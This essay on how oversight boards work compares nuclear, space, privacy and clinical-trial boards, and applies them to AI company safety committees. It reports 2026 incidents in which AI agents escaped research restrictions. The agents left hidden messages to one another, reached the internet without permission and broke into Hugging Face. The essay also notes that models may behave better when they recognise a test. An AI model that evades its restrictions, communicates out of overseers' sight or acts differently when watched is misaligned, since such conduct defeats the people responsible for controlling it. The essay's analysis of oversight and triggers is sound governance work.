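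Later audits of approved cases are more informative, because together with the rejections they allow a rough estimate of *d*. Suppose a board rejects two flawed proposals out of 100, and auditors then find serious flaws in 38 of the 98 it approved. The board received 40 flawed proposals and caught two, or 5%. If the auditors find no flaws, the board caught every flawed proposal they could recognise. Auditors can also check only a sample. A random 30 approved proposals would include about 12 flawed ones if the board was like the inattentive one in the table, and none if it was like the careful one. Auditors will miss some flaws, so this method tends to overestimate *d*.

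Submitting deliberately flawed proposals is the most direct way to measure *d*, because the tester knows what the board should have found. In 2009 GAO's investigators made up a medical device and sent a plan to test it on people to three private ethics boards, which review research before it begins. Two rejected the plan and one approved it. A single test of each board proves little, since even a good board can miss a flaw once. But if a board missed the flaw in ten separate tests, one could reasonably conclude that the board catches fewer than about a quarter of such flaws, because a board that caught a quarter would miss all ten only about 6% of the time.

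Such tests would be awkward for an AI company's safety committee. The committee may see only a few important releases a year, and its members should not spend hours reading a safety report on a model that does not exist. An outside auditor could instead remove one important result from a real report, see whether any member asked for it, and put it back before the vote. The chair would have to agree in advance, and members might resent the test. It would still be worth trying once or twice, because it checks whether members notice the kind of omission that the judges missed in the Page case.

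No AI board appears to publish results from any of these tests, including OpenAI's confidential committee, agency governance boards and the Super Intelligence Force. The Pentagon's steering committee must report its findings to Congress, but Congress did not ask for a record of what members changed in their staff's drafts.

A board that must keep its cases secret can still publish some figures on its decisions. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court handles some of the government's most sensitive cases and releases yearly totals. OpenAI could likewise publish how many releases its safety committee reviewed, changed, delayed or refused, without describing the models. If the numbers were so small that readers could guess which model had caused trouble, it could combine the totals for two or three years.

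The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra may be the closest thing so far to a later audit of an approved release, but the institute examined the model, not what the committee had done about it.

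## How have part-time boards of outside experts fared in government, and do full-time boards do better?

AI boards are too new, and mostly too private, to show how part-time members cope with supervising dangerous technical work for decades. Three older American bodies, which bring in outside experts to advise on nuclear reactors, space flight and anti-terrorism powers, have much longer public records. All or most of their members have been part-time. A fourth body, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites, has full-time members, so comparing it with the other three can help show whether full-time boards do better.

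These four cases, chosen because they are well documented, can suggest why boards succeed or fail but cannot establish it. The boards differ in subject, size and politics as well as in their members' hours, and accidents and resignations leave more evidence than quiet good work.

### The reactor safeguards committee

In June 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission about a new type of reactor planned near Detroit. It said there was too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe. The commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, approved construction two months later and did not publish the letter. Members of Congress were angry when they found out, and in 1957 Congress made the committee a statutory body. Since then the committee has had to report on each application to build or run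 a commercial power reactor, and its report goes into the public record of the application.

The committee has up to 15 part-time members, appointed for four-year terms by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), today's regulator. They give the work far more time than most members of AI boards seem to. For much of its history the full committee has met about ten times a year for up to three days, with smaller meetings in between. Those full meetings add up to as many as 30 days a year, whereas four two-hour meetings of the Pentagon's steering committee would add up to one working day. A permanent staff prepares the reviews and helps with the analysis. The staff work for the committee day to day, but the NRC employs them, so they are not fully independent.

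According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the committee of that name has a legal duty to advise on the hazards of reactors and the adequacy of proposed safety standards. It cannot refuse a licence. It has influence mostly because the NRC needs its letter to complete a licensing review, and the letter is public. By custom, the agency's most senior manager replies in writing to each recommendation, and the committee can write again if it finds the reply unconvincing. The law does not require the NRC to agree or even to reply, but a regulator that had ignored a published warning would be in serious trouble after an accident.

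In 2020 the committee helped change the design of a small reactor from the company NuScale. The reactor could cool itself in an emergency without pumps, using water that contained boron. Boron slows the chain reaction but stays behind when water boils. In March the committee pointed out that the steam would condense into water with too little boron, which might flow back into the core and restart the reaction. In August the journal *Science* reported that NuScale had changed the design to mix more boron into the returning water. The NRC's staff had been reviewing the design for about three years by then. Committee members still worried about mistakes operators might make while recovering from an accident, but they recommended approval, and the NRC approved the design soon afterwards.

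The committee was less effective before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because of a misleading gauge reading, the operators thought the system was full and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Carl Michelson, an engineer who also consulted for the committee, had already studied small leaks in reactors of this make and found that the gauge could be misleading in this way. A committee member saw an early draft of his study and asked questions based on it during the review of another plant, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

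President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It found that the committee's members were part-time, had a very small staff and relied heavily on the regulator's employees to follow up their concerns. The commission wanted to keep the members part-time, because it thought that making them full-time federal employees might reduce their independence and quality. It proposed giving the committee more staff for independent analysis, the freedom to choose which applications to review, and the right to demand a formal response from the regulator.

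In May 2025, however, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to reduce the committee's functions to the minimum the law requires, according to the NRC's website. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel Trims Agenda After New Order*, a summary of the official notice for the committee's July 2026 meeting, adds that reviews of permits and licences will cover only issues that are truly novel and noteworthy. The committee will do other work only if the NRC's commissioners direct it to. It still has a role in licensing but has lost much of its freedom to choose what it examines.

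There is a reasonable case for narrowing the committee's work, since members with limited time should not spend it repeatedly reviewing a familiar design. Kemeny's commission also wanted members to stop reviewing every application, but it would have let them choose which ones to review. Under the order, somebody has to decide that an issue is novel before the members look at it closely. NuScale's boron problem would probably have qualified, but a stuck valve and a misleading gauge in an ordinary power station, as at Three Mile Island, might not have.

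The committee is still working. In January 2026 it elected new officers, announced a new member and confirmed its meeting schedule (NRC 2026). According to the NRC's transcript of a later meeting with the committee, the agency's chairman opened by calling the members "a valued partner" in its safety decisions, then spoke of the most comprehensive reform of the agency in decades.

### NASA's safety panel and the loss of Columbia

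Congress created NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1968, a year after a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule during a test. Congress borrowed much of the reactor committee's wording, and asked the panel to advise on the hazards of NASA's operations and the adequacy of its safety standards. But it left out the most useful part of the committee's design, the rule that a reactor could not get a licence without the committee's letter. NASA could launch a space shuttle without consulting the panel.

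NASA's administrator appoints the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which has at most nine members. They have mostly been engineers, retired officers and executives with other commitments, and NASA provides their small staff. The panel can inspect programmes and recommend changes, but it cannot stop a flight.

In April 2002 the panel's departing chairman, Richard Blomberg, told a congressional committee that he had never been so concerned about the shuttle's safety. He feared that NASA was postponing upgrades and repairs to save money, and that nobody would know when the safety margin had become too thin. He was not worried about the next two flights. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

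The panel was right that shuttle safety was getting worse, but it did not predict this accident. Foam fell from the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing, whereas the panel had warned mainly about budgets, ageing equipment and staff. A warning as broad as Blomberg's is hard for a manager to act on because it does not identify a flight to cancel or a part to replace. This may be a natural weakness of part-time members, who can see that an organisation is under strain but are rarely close enough to the work to find the fault.

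NASA could also easily remove the panel's members. Two days after the accident, the *New York Times* reported that NASA had dismissed five of the nine members and two consultants after the panel warned of safety trouble unless the shuttle's budget grew. A sixth member, a retired admiral, was so upset that he quit. Some of those dismissed believed that NASA wanted to suppress their criticism, but NASA said it had changed the panel's charter to bring in members with better skills. Either way, the remaining members knew that NASA could replace them.

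The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, judged that the panel had had little influence on shuttle safety. It recommended an independent technical authority inside NASA rather than a stronger panel. The authority would have its own funding and would control the shuttle's technical requirements and any exceptions to them. This is some of the better evidence for full-time oversight, since the investigators evidently thought the job needed engineers who were there every day. But those engineers would also have power over particular decisions, which the panel had never had, so it is hard to tell how much of the expected benefit would come from their working full time.

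All nine members of the panel resigned that September, saying they wanted NASA and Congress to be free to redesign it. NASA issued a new charter in November and appointed new members, who were to report every quarter instead of once a year. In 2005 Congress told the panel to send its annual report to Congress as well as to NASA's administrator, and to monitor whether NASA was carrying out the accident board's recommendations. The members remained part-time.

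The new panel has sometimes been more specific. In December 2019, a software error kept Boeing's Starliner capsule from reaching the International Space Station on an uncrewed test flight. At a public meeting in February 2020, panel members revealed that Boeing had found and corrected another error during the flight, which could have made the capsule collide with a section it had just discarded. They called for a wider review of how Boeing tested its software. NASA and Boeing discussed the error publicly the next day, and NASA later required dozens of corrections before the capsule flew again. The panel made the problem public, but it does not deserve all the credit for the corrections, because an investigation was already under way.

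The panel continues to warn NASA in public. In September 2025, its members said SpaceX's crewed Moon lander could be years late for a landing planned for 2027.

### A privacy board that moved out of the White House

The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the terrorist attacks of 2001, wanted a board to protect civil liberties as the government gained new powers. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2004 but put it inside the White House. The president chose its five part-time members and could dismiss them at will.

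The arrangement lasted barely a year after the members started work. In May 2007 Lanny Davis, the only Democrat, resigned after administration officials made more than 200 changes to the board's first report to Congress. One change removed a passage about anti-terrorism programmes that intelligence officials had considered potentially problematic. The main trouble was that the members did not control their own report, rather than a lack of access or time, since they had seen secret programmes and written about them.

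Congress re-established the board later that year as an independent agency with its own staff and a right to see classified records. The chair became full-time and the other four members stayed part-time. midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025) notes that members serve staggered six-year terms and cannot be employees of the executive branch. The Senate must confirm them. Agencies do not have to follow the board's advice, but the board must tell Congress when the government goes ahead with a proposal the board advised against.

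The new board had no members for more than four years, until August 2012. Four part-time members then took office without a chair. By law only the chair could appoint staff, so they worked largely without permanent employees until the Senate confirmed David Medine as chair in May 2013. About a week after he started, newspapers began to publish secrets leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA).

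One of the leaks revealed that the NSA was collecting records of nearly all Americans' telephone calls. The records showed who had called whom and for how long, but not what they said. Judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had repeatedly approved the collection after hearing only from the government. The board read classified files, questioned officials and held public sessions with critics of the programme. In January 2014 it concluded, by three votes to two, that the law did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. It had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

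Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, partly because of the board. The leak had also caused a public outcry, a separate group of presidential advisers had recommended changes, and a federal appeals court had ruled that the law did not allow the programme. The board's finding about the programme's results was hard for supporters to dismiss because it came from people who had seen the secret evidence. The board, which had four part-time members, reached that finding within eight months of getting a chair and staff.

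The board has had more trouble keeping its members. It had no quorum from early 2017 to October 2018. In January 2025 President Trump removed its remaining Democrats, including Travis LeBlanc, a cybersecurity lawyer, and Edward Felten, a computer scientist. The chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, had been about to leave anyway. The Record reported that this left one Republican, who could not open or close projects, although staff could continue work the board had already approved.

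LeBlanc and Felten sued, and Judge Reggie Walton ruled in their favour on 21 May 2025. The order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) allowed the president to remove them only for cause, meaning a good reason such as neglect of duty. On 1 July the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended that ruling in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). According to Bloomberg Law, the appeals judges thought that Congress has to restrict the president's power to remove members explicitly, and that the board's statute does not.

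The dispute is over what Congress meant in 2007. Walton inferred protection from removal from the board's structure, which resembles that of other independent agencies. MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025) reports the Justice Department's argument that Congress rewrote much of the statute that year and would have mentioned a limit on removal if it had wanted one. In October 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on the firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

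A victory for both men might not have revived the board. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but Walton's order let Felten stay until 29 January 2026 at the latest. After that date the board would have only LeBlanc and the remaining Republican, and it needs three members for a quorum. Someone who wants to stop a board's work may not need to win in court, because members' terms run out while the case continues.

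### A full-time board for nuclear weapons sites

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board was designed to avoid several of these weaknesses. Congress set it up in 1988 to oversee safety at the sites where the Department of Energy makes, maintains and dismantles nuclear weapons. Its five members are full-time experts in nuclear safety, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the board has about 110 staff, roughly 65% of them in technical jobs. Some staff work at the sites as resident inspectors and publish weekly reports on what they see.

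The energy secretary must answer the board's formal recommendations in writing and in public. If the secretary accepts one, the department has to draw up a plan to carry it out. The law also gives the board a right to "prompt and unfettered access" to sites, people and information. The board cannot fine the department or shut a building, but its formal powers are much stronger than those of the reactor committee or NASA's panel.

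The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board seems to have worked well at first. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Organizational Assessment* (2018) draws on more than 84 interviews and the board's public documents. The board issued 31 of its 59 recommendations between 1990 and 1994, and all 31 have been closed. Energy Department officials told the academy that the board's early work had contributed substantially to their safety rules. No energy secretary had rejected a recommendation by 2018.

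The board sent the department an average of 221 letters, reports and other public documents a year between 1994 and 2006, but only 57 a year from 2013 to 2017. By 2018 it had made only two formal recommendations since 2012, and none for nearly three years. Members explained, reasonably, that they had already dealt with the easier problems, had fewer staff and were combining several reviews into one document. But the academy concluded that much of the decline came from disagreements among the members, who did not trust one another and could not agree on what the board was for. Some thought its oversight was essential, while others thought it was an unnecessary layer of bureaucracy.

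The members hardly ever discussed their work together. An open-government law requires such boards to deliberate in public, but the members avoided public meetings by voting electronically. Staff carried each member's changes to the others, who could accept or reject them without discussion. The board held three business meetings in 2017 and none in the first nine months of 2018. In May 2018, department staff and contractors came to Washington to brief the members on safety at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The meeting had been arranged more than a month ahead, but only two of the four members attended, although the other two were reportedly in the same building.

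The disagreements also kept the board from using extra review time it was offered. The Energy Department was revising an important nuclear safety regulation and at first proposed giving the board a week to review it. White House budget officials offered 90 days, but the members voted to decline and sent comments during the ordinary public consultation instead. Department officials complained that the board's documents "nibble around the edges of safety" and sometimes raised problems that the two staffs had already solved informally.

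The board later improved. By 2025 it had carried out 36 of the 41 management recommendations that GAO examined. Its score for employee engagement and satisfaction rose from about 39 out of 100 in 2017 to 70 in 2024. All the members from 2018 had left by 2025. Congress had helped by changing the law so that members could no longer stay on after their terms expired, except to preserve a quorum. Officials told GAO that the change was meant to replace members who were not cooperating.

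That change made it easier for the board to run short of members. The two members whom GAO interviewed had each waited more than a year between nomination and confirmation. A five-year term starts when the previous one ends, even if the seat is empty, so one of them joined nearly two years into hers. The board had all five members in only two of the eleven years from 2015 to 2025. It lost its quorum of three in October 2023, regained it in July 2024 and lost it again in January 2025.

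Thomas Summers, the acting chairman, left in October 2025 at the end of his second term. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) names Patricia Lee as the only remaining member, with a term ending in October 2027. She was still the only member in August 2026, according to an appeal by campaigners, nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026). The board had therefore had a quorum for only about six of the previous 34 months. Without a quorum, its staff and inspectors can keep working, but the board cannot hold hearings or issue the formal recommendations that oblige the secretary to respond.

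The board's access to information has also got worse. Lee (2026), in *Report to Congress*, wrote that the energy secretary had not formally denied any request in the second half of 2025, but that several answers were late or had not come. The board's staff spent five months trying to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory for nuclear weapons experiments. Meanwhile, leaders of the agency that runs the laboratory conditionally approved an exemption from rules on fire suppression and workers' safety, although the agency's own experts had found no technical justification. By the summer of 2026 the board was reporting outright refusals. Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, lists refused requests for unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities and operational databases.

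The loss of quorum may have encouraged the department to ignore the board, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the department also restricted the board's access in 2018, when four members were in office. Department officials told GAO in 2025 that the number of members made no difference to their daily dealings with the board.

### Is full-time membership the remedy?

In the table, only the two bodies with their own staff and the strongest legal rights to information lost their quorum.

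| Body | Access to information | Staff | Duty to respond | Protection from removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safeguards committee (part-time) | Reviews licence applications by law | NRC employees assigned to it | By custom | Four-year terms, but the NRC appoints members |
| NASA's safety panel (part-time) | Depends on NASA's cooperation | Small office that NASA provides | None in its founding law | Weak: NASA dismissed five of nine members |
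| Privacy board (full-time chair, part-time members) | Legal right to classified records | Its own | None, but the board tells Congress when agencies ignore its advice | Disputed in court |
| Defense nuclear board (full-time) | Legal right, with delays and refusals since 2025 | Its own, about 110 people | Energy secretary must reply in writing | Five-year terms, but presidents can leave seats empty |

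Full-time membership did not guarantee good oversight at the defense nuclear board. Its members were full-time during its productive early years, during the quarrels of the 2010s and when it ran out of people, so their hours cannot explain the differences between these periods. In 2017 they spent little of their time deliberating together, holding fewer business meetings than the part-time reactor committee normally held in four months.

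Time still matters, because resident inspectors who watch a plutonium building every week will notice things that a visiting professor would miss. But those inspectors are staff, and a part-time board could employ them too. The privacy board's report on telephone records suggests that part-time members can investigate a difficult subject properly if they have a full-time chair, their own staff and a right to see the evidence. The board's dependence on its chair was also a weakness, since the part-time members could not hire anyone until he arrived.

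A duty to respond seems useful but limited. When the defense nuclear board recommended clearer safety requirements in 2020, the department produced the plan required by law. Two of the most important documents in the plan were due in December 2024. In May 2025 the department told the board that it could not say when they would be ready, and they had still not appeared when Lee wrote to Congress. A secretary can accept every recommendation and carry out very few of them, so the acceptance rate is a poor measure of a board's influence, just as the approval rate is a poor measure of its care. The reactor committee has a weaker right to a reply but usually gives its advice at a better time, before the company has its licence and while it still has a strong reason to fix the problem. OpenAI's safety committee would be in a similar position if it always saw a model before release, but the company's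 published framework does not require this.

A legal right to information can also fail when an agency delays. The energy department did not need to refuse the board's questions about fire protection, because it could approve the exemption while they were still unanswered. A firmer rule would forbid the agency from deciding until the board had received the information. None of the four bodies appears to have such a rule for everything it oversees, although the reactor committee comes close in licensing.

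Rules meant to keep boards independent may have made vacancies more likely. The president nominates members of the privacy board and the defense nuclear board, the Senate confirms them, and the law limits how many can come from one party. Congress set these rules so that the agencies the boards oversee could not choose friendly members. But the White House and the Senate must agree on replacements, and they can stop a board from acting by leaving its seats empty. The NRC can fill a seat on the reactor committee itself, and NASA rebuilt its panel soon after every member resigned. However, this arrangement lets the agency under review pick its own reviewers and replace the ones it dislikes.

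The Pentagon's AI steering committee is unlikely to run short of members, because its seats go to whoever holds certain offices, but it is not independent of the department. An AI board of outside members could guard against both vacancies and a lack of independence if someone other than the overseen organisation chose the members and if departing members could stay until their successors arrived. The defense nuclear board used to let departing members stay until they were replaced, but Congress largely removed that rule to get rid of members who would not work together.

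## Can a board that meets every few months keep up with AI development?

Congress told the Pentagon's AI steering committee to meet at least every three months. Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 are a good test of that schedule, because the company has published dates for most of what went wrong and for its response. The test is hypothetical, since OpenAI does not appear to publish how often its own safety committee meets. A part-time board supervising OpenAI's models on a three-month schedule might have met on 1 July 2026 and again on 1 October.

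### Eleven decisions between two meetings

On 4 July, AI agents overloaded and crashed a software store inside OpenAI's research network. Staff rebuilt it and had resumed the company's cybersecurity tests by 8 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents taking those tests broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity on their own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in until more than a week after it began, so even a full-time board could not have stepped in to stop it.

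OpenAI made most of the decisions in this table after that discovery.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI decided |
|---|---|
| By 8 July | To resume cybersecurity tests after rebuilding the software store |
| 20 July | To shut down a service that ran code for training |
| Late July or August | To pause some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| After that pause | To resume smaller-scale training under stricter controls |
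| 7 August | To treat its unreleased Astra model as possibly Critical for cybersecurity, and pause Astra work that fell short of new controls |
| By 18 August | To keep its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | To restart its large training run |
| 1 September | To rate Astra Critical and accept its safeguards as sufficient |
| 3 September | To release Astra |
| 20 September and the days after | To stop a run in which an agent had reached the internet, then pause other work on its most capable models |
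| 28 September | To hold back GPT-6.1 Astra |

That makes eleven decisions between the two meetings, though another reader might split or combine some of them. OpenAI made several very quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the shutdown on 20 July, which came a day after the first alert. One night in August, staff concluded from the previous few days' tests that they could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced new controls the next day.

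OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, the day of the imagined second meeting, but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Board members who relied on their quarterly papers could have learned of the September pause and its end on the same day.

Other meeting dates would not have helped much. A quarterly meeting on a random day would have had about a 27% chance of falling in the 25 days between the first warning about Astra and its Critical rating, and about a 2% chance of falling in the two days between that rating and the release. A board that met on the first of every month would still have missed about three decisions between one meeting and the next.

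A board that met on 1 October might not meet again until January. On 29 October, OpenAI reorganised its published rules for how models should behave, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A week later, it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to a few vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI also gave this model a Critical cybersecurity rating.

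A quarterly board might have caught the problem that led to the Hugging Face attack. Agents began leaving messages for one another in the software store on 12 May and reached the internet on 26 May. One OpenAI team saw signs of this in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not know that the agents had built a message board. Board members meeting on 1 July could have asked whether any agent had got round its restrictions since their last meeting. If someone who knew what that team had seen had answered honestly, the board would have had ten days to act before the attack.

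### How a slow board stops a medical trial

Medicine provides the best example of part-time board members acting quickly enough to stop a project. Many large clinical trials have a data and safety monitoring board, usually a small group of doctors, statisticians and ethicists who have other jobs and meet a few times a year. These boards have ended trials of drugs that companies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars developing.

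In a typical trial, some patients get the drug and others a placebo, and neither the patients, their doctors nor, usually, the company paying for the trial know who got which. An independent statistician has the list, compares deaths and illnesses in the two groups, and shows the results only to the board. The board members therefore know something the managers do not, whereas managers of AI programmes usually know more than their boards. Keeping the results secret also prevents doctors and patients from dropping out because of an early trend that may be due to chance. The board can normally only recommend stopping the trial, but few sponsors would want to explain to regulators why they had ignored that advice.

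Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. Researchers commonly call a difference between two groups significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If a board applied this standard at each of five evenly spaced looks, it would raise a false alarm in about 14% of trials of a drug that had no effect. *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials* (O'Brien and Fleming, 1979) proposed limits that are very strict at first and relax as data accumulate, keeping the total risk of a false alarm at 5%.

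The limits apply to a z-score, which is the difference between the groups divided by how much that difference would typically vary by chance. With five looks, the limit at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*).

| Look | Share of the data collected | Stop if the z-score exceeds | How often chance alone would produce such a score at that look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | About 1 in 800 |
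| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | About 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | About 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | About 1 in 24 |

A z-score of 2.5 would pass an ordinary significance test, but the board would let the trial continue if that score came at the third look and would have enough evidence to stop it if the score came at the fourth. Members agree on the limits before they see any results, so they don't have to decide under pressure how much evidence is enough. Agreeing in advance also makes it harder for a sponsor to persuade them to move the limit once the results are bad.

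The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, used such limits in a trial of combined hormone therapy. Millions of women were taking hormones after menopause, and many doctors hoped the treatment would prevent heart disease. The trial enrolled 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, and the researchers planned to run it for about eight and a half years. The monitoring board reviewed the data twice a year.

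At the tenth review, on 31 May 2002, the z-score for invasive breast cancer was 3.19 in the direction of harm, past the limit of 2.32. A combined index of serious illnesses and deaths also pointed towards harm. The board recommended stopping the trial after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up, and the government institute that funded it announced its end on 9 July. There were about 38 breast cancers a year per 10,000 women taking hormones, compared with 30 in the placebo group, a difference too small for a doctor to have noticed among his or her own patients.

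The board used judgement as well as a formula. In 2000 and 2001 it had the investigators warn participants about extra heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, but let the trial continue because the overall balance of harms and benefits was uncertain. In 2002 it weighed the harms against fewer hip fractures and bowel cancers. It also let a companion trial of oestrogen alone continue.

The hormone trial ended more than five weeks after the board's meeting, but a sponsor can act much faster. In December 2006 the board monitoring a trial of about 15,000 people told Pfizer that 82 patients taking its heart drug torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer announced the same day that it was stopping the trial.

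### Why waiting costs more in AI

Meeting every six months was enough for the hormone board because harm built up slowly. About 8,500 women were taking the hormones, so a six-month delay would have caused three or four extra breast cancers on average. That harm would have been serious, but it was limited and members could estimate it. At Hugging Face, agents first ran code on one machine on 11 July and had administrator-level control of several groups of machines by the next day. Nobody could have estimated in advance how much damage such agents might do before a board's next quarterly meeting.

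Trial boards also count outcomes that doctors largely agree on, such as deaths and cancers, and they use the same measure throughout. OpenAI, however, changed how it measured Astra's hacking skill. The model scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench, and OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in widely used browser software. The change was sensible, but a board could not have applied one numerical limit to both tests.

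Developers also disagree about what the evidence requires. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI held back training, while Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. The companies were assessing different models, so both could have been right. But a monitoring board needs an agreed level of harm at which to stop development, and the industry does not have one.

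The goals are also harder to settle. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Saachi Jain on the need to find the right line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a model meets an obstacle. The hormone researchers faced a similar trade-off between cancers and fractures, which they handled partly by defining their combined index in advance. An AI company could likewise decide, before training a model, how many unauthorised actions it will tolerate in a fixed set of tasks.

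A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, whereas a drug affects a patient in the same way whether or not the board is watching. The UK AI Security Institute had this difficulty with its simulations of Astra. OpenAI warned that its figures on whether Astra would attack surrounding systems described behaviour under test conditions, not normal use. Board members may therefore not know whether a model that stays below a numerical limit in every test would also do so outside testing.

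### Which AI thresholds could serve as triggers?

Companies and governments have published many thresholds for advanced AI, but few are precise enough to trigger a board meeting without an argument over whether they have been crossed.

| Threshold | What crosses it | Difficulty in using it as a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Critical for cybersecurity | A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Experts must judge what counts as "many" and "well-protected" |
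| OpenAI: Critical for self-improvement | Among other signs, AI development at five times its 2024 speed for several months | The board would learn of it months late |
| Anthropic's policy of 2024 and 2025, since rewritten | Four times more effective computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements, since the last full assessment | Shows when to test a model, not whether it is dangerous |
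| European Union's AI Act | More than 10²⁵ calculations in training | Shows a model's size, and many models have crossed it |
| California's frontier AI law | A critical safety incident, which the developer must report within 15 days | The incident has already happened |

AI development could outpace a board that meets quarterly. OpenAI's 2025 framework illustrates its self-improvement threshold with the example of a new generation of models arriving after about four weeks of work. At that speed, three generations could arrive between two meetings, before enough months had passed for the board to confirm the trend.

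Thresholds based on computing power are the easiest to apply, because engineers can calculate when a training run will cross them. They work well as triggers for testing a model or notifying the board, but less well for stopping work, because better training methods can make a model more dangerous without using much more computing power.

A better trigger for stopping work might be the point when staff can no longer rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI reached that point with Astra 25 days before the final rating, which would have given a board time to meet and read the evidence. However, managers decide what they can rule out, which is a weakness. An outside tester could make that judgement instead, or the company could set a test score in advance above which it must assume the capability is present.

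Specific security events, such as an agent reaching the live internet without permission, may be even better triggers because they leave staff less room to argue about whether the trigger applies. If OpenAI had used this trigger in May, and the team that saw the activity had reported it, the trigger would have gone off more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Any list of triggers needs regular revision. Much of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, when such risks were still theoretical, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Revising the list suits a quarterly board, because members can consider a threshold for several weeks without delaying a decision about a particular model. They should revise thresholds before test results arrive, for the same reason trial boards do.

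### Acting between meetings

A trigger can stop work immediately and leave the board to decide when it restarts. OpenAI already has a version run by its staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that a likely violation of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic.

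The arrangement worked only partly on 20 September. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run did not stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after acknowledging the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

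According to the Chinese technology site IT Home, OpenAI says its Control Room system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If that works, most of the remaining delay will come from people deciding whether to give the order. A part-time board can help shorten that delay by deciding months ahead who may give the order and which alerts require it.

If only a quarterly meeting could restart the work, a stop would last about 45 days on average, even if it was a false alarm. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days by the company's own count, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Managers facing a six-week stop would have a strong reason to set the trigger so high that it never went off. Requiring members to meet within a few days of a stop would reduce this pressure.

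Conditions for restarting need to be as clear as the trigger. In September OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The company then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and fixed the flaws they found. A board could have specified in advance that restarting required such a test, and what counted as passing. OpenAI has also promised in general terms to slow or stop work that poses "an unacceptable safety risk", but the company decides what is unacceptable, so the promise is not a trigger.

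Board members could take turns on call, as the surveillance court's judges do. On a board of four, each would be on duty for 13 weeks a year. The duty member could order a stop after a short briefing, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken approval, and the full board could decide on the restart. But the duty member would still have another job, and a machine learning professor and a retired general might treat the same alert very differently. Staff who can choose when to raise a matter might wait for a more sympathetic member's week.

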